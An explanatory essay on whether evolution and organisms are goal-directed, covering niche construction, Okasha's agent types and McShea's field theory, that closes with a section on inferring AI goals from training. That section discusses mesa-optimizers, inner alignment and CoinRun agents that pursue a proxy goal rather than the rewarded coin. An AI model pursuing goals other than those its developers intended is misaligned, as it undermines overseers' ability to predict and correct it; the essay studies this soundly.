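If organisms keep their surroundings within comfortable limits, selection from those surroundings should be steadier and weaker than selection from, say, the weather. A nest keeps eggs at similar temperatures in warm and cold springs, so a cold spring should make less difference to which chicks survive. Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, using published measurements from wild populations.

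The measurements were selection gradients. A selection gradient, β, is the change in relative fitness that goes with a change in one trait when the other measured traits stay the same. With two traits, measured in standard deviations from their averages, the equation is

relative fitness = 1 + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + error.

If the gradient for leg length is 0.2, a chick with legs one standard deviation longer than average, but otherwise average, should have fitness 20% above average. Unlike the simple covariance in the Price equation, the gradient accounts for correlated traits, as long as they have been measured and don't always occur together.

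For each trait, two researchers decided independently whether the selection came mainly from something that organisms had made or chosen, from something else, or from a mixture. They did this without seeing the gradients, and they agreed almost perfectly. The numbers of gradients were as follows:

| Source of selection | Measured over several years | Measured in several places |
|---|---|---|
| Made or chosen by organisms | 48 | 71 |
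| Mixed | 463 | 84 |
| Neither made nor regulated by organisms | 534 | 102 |
| Total | 1,045 | 257 |

Clark and colleagues' clearest result was that selection gradients varied substantially less between years when organisms had at least partly made or chosen the source of selection than when they had not. They compared the average difference between two randomly picked years, which is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, for a gradient whose standard deviation between years is σ. The 99% credible intervals for the two groups, which contain the true values with 99% probability according to the statistical model, did not overlap. The result held both for objects such as nests and burrows and for animals' choices of such things as prey, habitats and flowers. It also held in 98.3% of simulations in which they deliberately misclassified a tenth of the data.

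Selection from organism-made sources was also weaker on average, but here the estimates for the two groups partly overlapped when mixed cases counted as organism-made. Selection seemed to vary slightly less from place to place when organisms were involved, but the pattern reversed when the researchers used only studies that contained both kinds of source. They put little weight on either of these place-to-place results because the samples were small.

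The number of gradients also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 48 purely organism-made gradients in the first column come from three studies of three species. Most of the comparison therefore depends on the mixed cases and on the original researchers' opinions about what was causing selection. Clark and colleagues call their analysis provisional.

They left out mate choice, partly because few studies separate it from fighting between rivals. So we can't conclude that peahens select more steadily than frost does. A peahen doesn't regulate peacocks the way a bird regulates the temperature of its eggs, and if peahens' taste shifts with the males available, as the frogs' does, their selection might be very unsteady.

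If parents respond to cold weather by keeping their nest warm, the warm nest is a product of goal-directed behaviour. Clark's results therefore suggest that goal-directed behaviour has a measurable effect on selection. But a good nest usually reduces selection for hardy chicks, which is different from steering chicks towards a new form. The study's categories also depend on whether organisms regulate the source of selection, so they would treat a pupal case and a carefully planned burrow alike.

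### Does the builder direct evolution?

Advocates of niche construction believe that it does more than keep selection steady. In *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler (2017) argue that organisms change selection in an "orderly, directed and sustained manner" and so help to direct adaptive evolution. In a later article, *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different*, Laland says that the results from nests and burrows support this view but do not prove that niche construction biases evolution itself. The results show a difference in selection but do not establish how the organisms evolve in response.

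Laland's sceptical co-authors doubt that the changes have any consistent direction. Organisms often make their surroundings worse. Parasites competing inside the same host, for example, may use it up so quickly that they kill it. Laland answers that animals must, on average, change their surroundings in ways that help them in the short term, or they would die. This seems right, but he also accepts that an activity that helps now can do harm over many generations. The claim that the changes tend to help the builder in the short term is much weaker than the claim that they are biased towards some evolutionary result.

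Critics also reply that if beavers build useful dams because selection favoured ancestors that did so, then the bias that dams introduce is itself a product of selection. *Evolutionary significance of niche construction*, a page on the advocates' own website, largely concedes this. It says that niche construction is orderly mostly because it evolved through earlier selection, but adds that organisms also learn and respond to their surroundings, so their genes don't fix everything they do.

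The best example for the advocates is dairy farming. Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but many adults can't. Where people kept dairy animals, adults who could digest lactose did better, and the genes for it spread. Later research found that dairy farming came before the spread of these genes, not after it as biologists had long supposed. Selection had given people the ability to learn and invent, but there are no genes for dairy farming itself whose earlier success would explain the practice.

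The sceptics accept these facts but see no need for a new theory. On their view, dairy farming changed people's food, as a change in climate might have done, and natural selection then acted on the population. They reserve the term "evolutionary process" for natural selection, mutation, migration and chance, which directly change gene frequencies. Laland would extend it to anything that systematically biases selection. This part of the dispute is mostly about how to define the term. A builder's habits, like the fox's teeth, can be a product of selection and also a cause of further selection.

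Dairy farmers wanted milk and had no idea that dairying would change their descendants' genes. Nobody in the dispute needs to claim that they intended this change. So people may cause an evolutionary result without having anything like it in mind, even when the bias comes from human plans that past selection doesn't fully explain.

### Goals inside organisms

In *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, Denis and Raymond Noble agree with Dawkins that evolution has no long-term goal, but argue that organisms have short-term goals and direct their evolution towards them. They start from a program that Dawkins wrote to show the power of cumulative selection. It begins with 28 random characters, makes copies with occasional errors, and keeps whichever copy is closest to METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. In the version the Nobles describe, the program reaches the phrase in 43 generations, whereas typing at random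 would take far longer than the age of the universe. Dawkins pointed out that real evolution has no target phrase.

The Nobles think our immune system does something similar. When a new microbe arrives, certain immune cells begin to mutate the genes for their antibodies, the proteins that recognise invaders. The mutation rate in the relevant stretch of DNA rises about a million-fold, to roughly one change per thousand letters each time a cell divides, while the rest of the DNA barely changes. Cells whose antibodies fit the microbe multiply and the others die, so the body soon has antibodies that fit better. Each mutation happens by chance, but the system controls when and where mutations happen. The process continues until some antibodies fit, and it can work against many different microbes. The Nobles conclude that the system has the goal of protecting the organism.

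This process looks goal-directed by the usual test, since it reaches the same end from different starting points. But Dawkins's program contains its target phrase, whereas nothing in the body describes the right antibody before a cell happens to make one. Antibodies are tested against the microbe itself. The selection also takes place among cells inside one body, and the animal's young don't inherit all of the result. So the example shows that a goal-directed system can use selection, not that the evolution of species has a goal.

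The Nobles accept that the mechanism itself evolved by natural selection, but they think it then changed how later evolution worked. The philosopher Rama (2025) argues more generally, in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, that organisms help determine what selection can favour by regulating their interactions with their surroundings. If so, it is misleading to describe selection as something the outside world does to a passive organism.

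In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) reject the view that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this view could advance experimental research, and think complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same facts better.

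The immune system supports their side more than the Nobles'. Biologists can describe how the microbe triggers mutation, which cells survive and how such a system could have evolved, and calling the result a goal adds no prediction. The Nobles could reply that they also accept feedback and evolution, and use "goal" only to name what such a system tends to achieve. That use is legitimate, but a goal in this sense isn't an alternative to a mechanism.

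DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism has less force against claims about animals that learn and choose. The idea that a jay is looking for a certain kind of moth does lead to experiments, such as changing which moths it finds. That idea is about what one kind of animal perceives and remembers, and it would not help in studying a slime mould.

### How much the selector had in mind

Dawkins's program contains a letter-by-letter description of its result, but no breeder has ever had a complete description of theirs. *Artificial selection is not Intelligent Design*, on The Panda's Thumb, points out that until recently breeders could only choose parents by traits they could see or measure, without knowing which genes produced them. Its author remembers a poultry company in the 1970s that recorded ten traits of its birds on a mainframe computer and still knew little about the genetics behind them.

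The table ranks the cases by how much of the evolutionary outcome the selector represented, from most to least. For the animals, the middle column gives the most we could reasonably attribute to them.

| Selector | What the selector had in mind | What it didn't have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| The poultry company | Future flocks that do better on ten traits | The genetic changes responsible |
| Belyaev | A population of tame foxes, perhaps with the features on Darwin's list | Which genes or accidents would produce those features |
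| A farmer who replants the best potatoes | Good potatoes next season | Bigger seeds |
| A peahen | A male with certain features | Any change in later peacocks |
| People cutting wild cereals | A meal, and seed to sow | Plants that can't scatter their seeds |
| A beaver | A dam or a pond | Any effect on which beavers leave more young |
| Termites | A mound at the right temperature, if anything | The lizards whose eggs hatch there |

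Belyaev chose which foxes to breed only by their behaviour, so he wasn't selecting for the other features of domestic animals, though he predicted that tame foxes would develop them. Whether those features count as intended depends on whether we include what he expected or only what he was trying to produce.

The peahen ranks above the people cutting cereals, although people can plan much further ahead, because she may prefer a male for the feature that her choice makes more common. The harvesters needn't have noticed the feature they were spreading. A farmer who did notice it, and deliberately kept seed from plants that had it, would rank with the potato farmer or higher.

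A selector's place in the table has little to do with how much it changed the organisms it selected. Belyaev had a clear aim and a strict rule, and he made foxes that were already fairly calm much friendlier. The people who cut wild cereals were near the bottom of the table, but they may have helped to produce plants that can no longer spread without us.

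## Could the whole process count as goal-directed?

No breeder, farmer or beaver has planned the whole evolution of a species, so if evolution has a goal, the goal must belong to the process itself. Most biologists say it has no goal, yet many of them write as if natural selection wanted things. A few researchers have argued that some large-scale trends in evolution really are goal-directed.

### Organisms as agents and nature as an agent

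Biologists who write about goals in evolution may be treating natural selection as an agent, like Dennett's Mother Nature (Okasha's type 2), or treating evolved organisms as agents (his type 1). *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same title, illustrates type 1 with a cactus. The cactus has no thoughts, but a biologist may say that its goal is to survive and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it.

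Biologists also say that female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will die and don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that such a statement is about why the behaviour evolved, so it can be useful even if the rat knows and wants nothing. The claim that a peahen wants a particular mate is different because it is about what goes on in her head.

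Okasha thinks type 1 thinking works when an organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's own fitness. A bird's wings, eyes and nest-building all help it to leave descendants, so it makes sense to ask what the bird as a whole is trying to do. Most organisms come close to having unity of purpose because they have ways of stopping their genes from gaining at one another's expense. For instance, when an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of getting into any given egg or sperm.

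Okasha describes three cases in which the unity partly breaks down. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* have an X chromosome with genes that prevent them from making any sperm with a Y. They produce far fewer viable sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for that X chromosome. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, but the ant gains nothing. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, but no goal of the mother's could explain the killing.

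Wilson doubts that the unity-of-purpose condition draws a clear line. If every trait had to serve one goal, hardly any organism would meet it, and people have conflicting motives too. But if the condition allows some disunity, we could say that a plant with genes that make it male-sterile has decided to tolerate those genes. Unity of purpose must therefore be a matter of degree, and Okasha says that it usually holds only approximately.

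Natural selection does much worse by this standard than a fly or an ant, because if it were an agent, it would constantly be working against itself. In the fruit fly, it favours both the X chromosome and any gene elsewhere in the fly that can suppress the X chromosome's effect. It favours flukes that make ants climb, but would also favour ants that resisted.

Okasha himself objects that type 2 thinking, which pictures nature as an agent, encourages the mistaken belief that selection leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. According to Wilson, Okasha found no general proof that selection maximizes fitness, because the models that give this result make assumptions that don't always hold. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that type 2 thinking is probably more harmful than useful, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

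### Darwinian paranoia

In 2009 Godfrey-Smith called agential thinking about evolution something of a trap. He used Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to explain every evolutionary outcome by reasons, plots and strategies. Talk of agendas draws on the mental skills people use to deal with each other, and Godfrey-Smith thought anyone who starts applying them to genes will find it hard to stop.

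Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, supports him by citing a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. They showed adults an animation in which two triangles and a circle move in and out of a larger square, and the viewers attributed intentions and goals to the shapes. If people attribute goals even to triangles, a biologist's feeling that natural selection has a strategy is not much evidence that it has one.

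Dennett replied that he had expected to find many bad examples in Godfrey-Smith's book but found none. He also did not object to mixing the metaphorical and the literal, because he saw no sharp line between having beliefs and being usefully described as having them.

Veit tries to supply the missing examples. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally floats as single cells, but mutants soon appear that make a glue and form a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Further mutants then appear that use the oxygen without making glue, and as they multiply, the mat collapses. Biologists call these cells cheats, which suggests that a group of cells would do best to get rid of them. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed instead that the cheats could found new mats. In an experiment published in 2014, Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle used the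 cheats had higher fitness than groups that purged them.

Veit thinks the word "cheat" had made this possibility hard to see, and the biologist Corina Tarnita recommends speaking of "producers" and "non-producers" instead. The experiment shows that the label can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that the label held anyone back, because Rainey and Kerr used it themselves when they proposed the idea. Veit also admits that the mistake may have been calling these cells cheats rather than thinking of cells as agents at all. The example is about treating bacteria as agents, so it doesn't directly count against treating natural selection as one.

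In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), the biologist Andy Gardner defends agential thinking on the grounds that all models contain fictions, such as perfectly straight lines, and that scientists should judge models by their predictions. To say that a trait has a best value, we need an agent with a goal that the trait could serve well or badly. A biologist can then predict how the trait should differ between species or conditions, without assuming that any real trait is perfect.

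Gardner also thinks we can use evolutionary theory to identify the agent. He appeals to Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930, which relates the increase in fitness due to selection to the inherited variation in fitness. He takes the theorem to show that the individual organism is the agent and its own fitness is the goal. Where relatives affect each other's success, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Okasha replied, in a passage that Veit quotes, that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Even if Gardner is right, his agents are organisms, genes and some groups, so he gives good reasons for type 1 thinking but hardly any for type 2.

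### A step that only a planner would take

To see whether natural selection behaves like an agent that maximizes fitness, we can compare it with one. Suppose an asexual organism has two genes that each come in an old and a new version. With both old versions, its fitness is 1.0. With one old and one new, it is 0.95, because they work badly together. With both new versions, it is 1.1.

If 1% of the population has exactly one new version and the rest have none, the ratio of the first group to the second falls by 5% every generation, halving about every 14 generations. After 90 generations, about one organism in 10,000 still has a new version.

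A planner who knew the three fitness values would protect these organisms until the second new version appeared among them. Suppose that took ten generations. Her line would then overtake a line that had stayed at 1.0 within six more generations, since 0.95¹⁰ × 1.1⁶ is about 1.06, and its lead would grow every generation after that.

The population can still reach the better combination by luck. Suppose each gene mutates to its new version once in 100,000 births. A population of a million would contain about 400 organisms with one new version at any time, because new mutations keep replacing those that selection removes. An offspring with both new versions would appear about once in 250 generations. Roughly five out of six of the lines descended from such offspring would die out early by chance, so the population would wait about 1,400 generations on average for one to succeed.

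The example shows that natural selection lacks foresight, but an agent can be short-sighted. Dennett's dull engineers might also reject a change that made their design slightly worse. While selection removes the organisms with one new version, average fitness rises a little, from 0.9995 to 1.0. So we could still think of natural selection as an agent that wants fitter organisms but never looks more than one step ahead.

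### Selection that lowers average fitness

That way of thinking fails when an organism's success depends on what the others do. Suppose the organisms in a population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. The table shows how many offspring the organism on the left has. Offspring behave as their parent did.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 |
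| Defector | 5 | 1 |

Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator has 3x offspring on average, because it gets 3 when it meets another cooperator and nothing otherwise. A defector has 5x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors are therefore always ahead, by 1 + x. The average for the whole population is

x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²,

which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does. In between, it falls whenever x falls. The share of cooperators in the next generation is 3x² divided by this average, so a population that starts with 1% defectors changes as follows:

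| Generation | Share of cooperators | Average number of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3% | 1.09 |

At the start the population almost triples every generation, and by the end it barely replaces itself. Nothing has interfered with selection, and the Price equation gives the right change in the share of cooperators at every step. The earlier result that selection raises average fitness depends on the assumption that each type's fitness stays fixed, but here the fitness of both types falls as defectors spread.

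In this example, a defector has more offspring than a cooperator would have with the same partner, whether the partner cooperates or defects. So a biologist who uses Type 1 thinking, treating each organism as an agent that wants as many offspring as possible, will correctly predict defection. Treating natural selection as an agent that wants to raise average fitness would lead the biologist to wrongly predict cooperation.

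If partners were always clones, cooperators would have 3 offspring each and defectors 1, so cooperation would spread instead. This fits Gardner's view that we can treat a group as an agent only if there is little or no selection within it, as in a group of clones. Whether selection benefits the group depends on how the population is organised, so we can't assume that the group's good is the goal of natural selection.

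A defender of type 2 thinking could say that natural selection only wants the more successful type to spread, and never wanted a high average. That description is true in both examples, but only because it now means no more than that selection occurs.

### McShea's field theory

In 2023 the biologist Daniel McShea argued that most of the proposed large-scale evolutionary trends would count as goal-directed if they really occurred. He does not think any mind or inner drive guides them. His argument starts from the two usual signs of goal-directedness, persistence (returning to a course after a disturbance) and plasticity (finding that course from many starting points). A homing torpedo shows both as it tracks a ship.

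McShea's field theory explains how goal-directed systems do this. A larger physical structure, which he calls a field, surrounds the system and guides it. The torpedo follows the sound that spreads from the ship, a sea turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to get back to the beach where it hatched, and a bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of food. The turtle needs a brain to use the magnetic field, but the information about which way the beach lies comes only from the field. Since the field is already there, the future doesn't have to cause the system's present behaviour. To guide a system reliably, a field must also stay stable long enough for the system to respond.

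McShea compares an evolving species to the torpedo and its ecology to the sound. His main example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar that settled on the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. Aldabra probably had no predators, so the birds could feed and nest on the ground, and they evolved to be flightless. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island emerged again, rails from Madagascar recolonised it and also became flightless.

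Fields can also act on a much larger scale. As oxygen increased in the atmosphere from about 2.5 billion years ago, most lineages of microbes evolved towards greater tolerance of it, over more than 500 million years. McShea even counts trends as goal-directed when they happen only because a physical limit prevents change in one direction. If the first birds were about as small as birds can be, later species could only be the same size or larger, so average size would increase even if being large were no advantage. Trends away from a purely mathematical limit, such as the fact that variation can't fall below zero, don't count, and neither do trends that arise by chance.

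The rail is weaker evidence than it appears. Both populations came from the same species and settled on the same island, so the case shows that evolution can repeat itself but not that it reaches the same end from different starting points. Nor did anyone observe either population's evolution drift off course and return. Cases in which very different animals evolved similar features, such as wings, are better evidence of plasticity.

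Mate choice also creates a problem for field theory. McShea allows that an ecological field could favour a coat colour that attracts mates, and a steady preference might well act like a field. But in Fisher's runaway process, the females' preference is a trait of the same species as the males' ornament and changes along with it. Field theory may therefore exclude one of the most dramatic trends that choosing animals can cause, although it includes the microbes' slow adaptation to oxygen.

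### Is a ball in a bowl goal-directed?

A ball dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point, and it rolls back if nudged. It is persistent and plastic, so these two signs alone would make it goal-directed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who helped introduce them, tried to exclude such cases by adding a further condition. McShea accepts the ball as goal-directed to a small degree. He thinks goal-directedness ranges from simple cases like this one to the wants of animals, and that researchers can measure how reliably a system returns to its course.

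Okasha thinks that this whole approach has failed as a definition. Besides counting the ball as goal-directed, it often doesn't identify which end is the goal, since the same behaviour may fit several. It also has trouble with goals that no longer exist. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up, so it can't reach the end that supposedly defines its behaviour. And people often pursue a goal briefly and then give up, so behaviour can be goal-directed without being persistent.

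McShea could answer some of this, because he offers persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness, not as a definition of it. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) objects to field theory on other grounds. It classes the theory among views that explain the ends of living things by phenomena that involve no norms, or standards by which something could go right or wrong. McShea says a goal-directed trend can fail to reach its goal, but a ball stuck on the side of the bowl fails only in the sense that it doesn't get to the bottom.

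Okasha suggests looking inside the system instead. A system can produce goal-directed behaviour by representing the goal internally, comparing it with how things are, and acting to reduce the difference. Such a representation, which need not be conscious, would explain how the salmon can aim at a stream that has dried up. Okasha is unsure whether the idea covers every process that biologists call goal-directed, such as the growth of a tadpole into a frog. If no such idea works, he thinks we should conclude that these processes have little in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim.

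Natural selection has nothing that could serve as the inner state. The rails became flightless because birds that flew less left more young, and no description of a flightless rail existed before the first flightless rail did. Okasha therefore holds that organisms are goal-directed but the evolutionary process is not.

### Can evolution learn?

A short-sighted process might still improve with experience. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) point out in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that learning also works by small adjustments. A system that keeps changing slightly in response to success and failure can learn from the past and use that knowledge to guide what it does later. They think formal results linking learning to evolution could help explain why some organisms evolve more readily than others, how ecosystems become organised, and how separate organisms came to form larger individuals.

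For evolution to learn in this way, past selection must affect which new variants are likely to appear, as well as which traits organisms have now. For example, suppose that an animal does badly if its legs don't match. In some animals a separate gene controls the length of each leg, while in others one gene controls both. When conditions favour longer legs, the animals with separate genes have to pass through a lopsided stage, like the organisms with fitness 0.95. The animals with a shared gene need only one mutation to go straight from a fitness of 1.0 to 1.1.

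Each time conditions change, the first animals to adapt will usually have shared control, so it spreads along with the legs it produces. After many changes, most of the population has it. The population then adapts faster, even to leg lengths it has never had. In this respect, the population resembles a person who has learned a general rule from particular cases.

This has something in common with foresight, because past events have prepared the population for conditions it hasn't met yet. The University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016) presents Watson's work as a better explanation of how evolution produces apparently intelligent designs. That seems fair if "intelligent" means that experience improves later performance.

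But the population still has no representation of the future. Mutations may shorten the legs as often as they lengthen them, so useful mutations don't arise because the animals need them. Unlike the planner, the population never accepts lower fitness now for a later benefit. Shared control removes the lopsided stage without anyone planning a way through it, but it helps only while the future resembles the past. If one large leg became an advantage, as one large claw is for male fiddler crabs, shared control would hold the population back. A breeder who had never seen such an animal could imagine one and work towards it.

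*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further and describes a process of adaptation that doesn't need natural selection. It suggests that networks of genes, chemical reactions or species might store patterns, generalise from them and solve difficult problems. Natural selection might then sometimes preserve adaptations that this process had found. So far there is an argument that such evolution could happen, but no evidence of how often it does. If it is common, natural selection would be even less like a designer, because some adaptations would originate in this other process.

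### Which definitions admit the process

Whether natural selection is goal-directed depends on what we require of a goal:

| What a goal requires | Does natural selection meet the requirement? |
|---|---|
| An inner representation of the end | No, because nothing in the process represents a future organism |
| A program that directs the process, as Mayr held | No, because evolution has no such program |
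| Unity of purpose | No, because selection favours genes and species that work against each other |
| Raising average fitness | Only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness stays fixed |
| Using past experience to adapt better later | Sometimes, if new conditions resemble old ones |
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes, for some trends under stable conditions |

The requirements that exclude natural selection are closest to what people ordinarily mean when they say that someone has a goal. A person who wants to get to Rome has some idea of Rome, and may take a road that leads away from it at first. The last requirement, persistence and plasticity, is much weaker, and anyone who adopts it should be ready to accept some odd goals. If persistence and plasticity are enough, the population of cooperators and defectors has the goal of universal defection, the state in which its members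 have the fewest offspring on average. The population moves toward that state from any mixture of the two, and does so again if someone adds more cooperators later.

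## Reading an artificial agent's goals from its training

Natural selection has produced animals with goals, even though it may have none itself. Machine-learning engineers also use a process that keeps whatever works, and it produces programs that seem to have goals, such as those that play games. So one way to infer such a program's goals is to ask what its training favoured, just as biologists work out what a heart is for by asking what selection favoured.

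### How a model learns

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which usually start out random. During training, an algorithm scores the network's output, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. This method is called gradient descent because engineers usually think of it as reducing an error. After many such steps, the network is much more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well.

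Suppose a game character has a single parameter, θ, and jumps over a pit with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It scores 1 if it jumps and 0 if it falls in, so its average score is p. If θ starts at 0 and each step of training adds four times the slope of p, which is p(1 − p), the probability of jumping goes from 50% to 73%, then 86% and 91%. In a real game, the algorithm has to estimate the slope from the character's attempts. The brown beetles spread in a similar way, but their percentages were shares of a population, while these are the probability that a single character jumps.

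### Training compared with selection and breeding

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, draws an analogy between selection and learning. A population's traits and a learning system's dispositions both affect their surroundings, and feedback from those surroundings determines which ones persist. Butlin accepts that the analogy is imperfect, and some of the differences matter a great deal for goals.

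Selection needs a population whose members differ, but ordinary training changes a single model. The alternatives to that model are only slightly different parameter settings, which the algorithm never has to build. Unlike mutation, gradient descent changes a parameter because the change should raise the score. It still lacks foresight, since it follows the slope at the current setting and can get stuck where every small change would lower the score.

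A trainer can also look inside the network, save a copy, and restart training from that copy under different conditions, which is impossible when frost or a peahen does the selecting. Belyaev could not go back to his first foxes and repeat the experiment with their coats hidden from the people who scored them.

In this respect training is closer to breeding than to natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe AI development as domestication, because people control which systems get copied, altered and released. They add that engineers, unlike Darwin's breeder, often direct the variation as well as the selection.

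### From functions to goals

Butlin extends the selected-effects account of functions to learning. If training preserved some feature of a network because of an effect it had, producing that effect is the feature's function. For example, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and some pattern of activity inside it may have the function of indicating pandas.

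A heart has a function but no goals, and Butlin says the same of AlexNet. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system gets the correct answer after each attempt. The label it gave one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

In reinforcement learning, the system gets a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situations it meets later. An action that earns nothing now may therefore be worth taking because of where it leads. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of the error

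R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a player at a fork can go left, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or right into an empty room where opening a door earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm corrects half of each error. On the first trip to the right, entering the room earns nothing, but opening the door raises the estimate for that action to 5. On the second trip, the error for going right is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, which is more than the 1 point for going left.

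The player now goes right because going right leads to the door. Butlin calls such training sensitive to instrumental value, and he thinks that only systems with a history of this kind have goals. On his view, a network trained by supervised learning to copy the player's every move would have no goals. The player itself would still have goals after its parameters stopped changing.

The copy also goes right at the fork, so the verdict on it is awkward for anyone who wants to predict what it will do. But Butlin is asking what makes it correct to judge a system by whether it achieves something, and he says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

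He also denies goals to language models trained only to predict the next word, because their guesses during training do not affect the text they see next. He wrote this in 2022, when developers were already adding reinforcement learning to such models. A model that has learned from rewards over long tasks would seem to meet his conditions, though that would not settle which goal it has.

### Humans as the model of a trained system

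*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in because people designed it to, but it doesn't pursue any goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside the system. Training might produce a network that does this, which they call a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". Its objective may differ from the one used to train it.

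They illustrate this with human evolution. To a first approximation, they say, evolution selects organisms for inclusive fitness. Plants respond with fixed habits, but humans make plans to get food, company and sex and to avoid pain. In our ancestors' environment, these goals were correlated with having descendants, but people can now pursue them and decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection might favour such substitutes, or proxies. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler. Early humans also had no way to learn from their senses that DNA existed, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn theory of what it was.

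The analogy with evolution is a good explanation of why a process that rewards one thing might produce a creature that wants another. But "evolution's objective" is a risky phrase, since natural selection doesn't always raise average fitness and represents no objective that people without children could be disobeying. A trainer, by contrast, has an intention and writes a scoring rule. The rule may fail to capture what she wants, which Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem. Or the rule may be right and the system may still pursue something else, which they call the inner alignment problem. They offer evolution only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that the inner alignment problem can happen, and they say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

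### Objections to the analogy

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the scrutiny should have come sooner. He criticizes the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead during training. The part of his essay titled *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes the argument he rejects. According to that argument, evolution slowly built human minds, which then improved their abilities far faster than evolution could, so gradient descent may also build something that learns much faster than gradient descent does.

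In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. The animals of one generation together perform billions of steps of learning. When they die, what they learned is lost, and selection only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Training an AI involves no such loss, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Pope has also argued that changing a system based on its internal workings gives better control than changing it based only on results, even if the person doing so does not understand the system. Gradient descent uses a model's internal workings in this way, whereas natural selection depends only on how organisms fare.

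*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that being able to explain one episode doesn't make evolution worthless as evidence, because that standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases. Pope answers, in a reply that appears with it, that two cases can look alike but have entirely different causes, in which case we can learn nothing about one from the other. In *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, the philosopher Reydon (2025) similarly argues that anyone who borrows from evolutionary theory must show that the likeness they find is close enough to support the same kind of explanation.

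Pope and Reydon are right that we can't infer from the human case how often gradient descent produces unintended goals. But Pope's essay is mainly about abilities, and Hubinger's claim about goals needs much weaker evidence from evolution, because one example is enough to show that a process that selects by results can produce something with other aims. To find out whether gradient descent does this too, it is better to train a network and examine it than to argue from evolution.

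### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game that researchers built to test how well trained agents perform on levels they haven't seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of each level, with a single coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

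In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with a coin at the right-hand end, beside a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. If the agent had blundered into the obstacles, that would have been a failure of ability.

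An agent's score alone may not show whether it learned to pursue the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test with the same kind of training, in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because a character running to the right often hits it by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The paper suggests that the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

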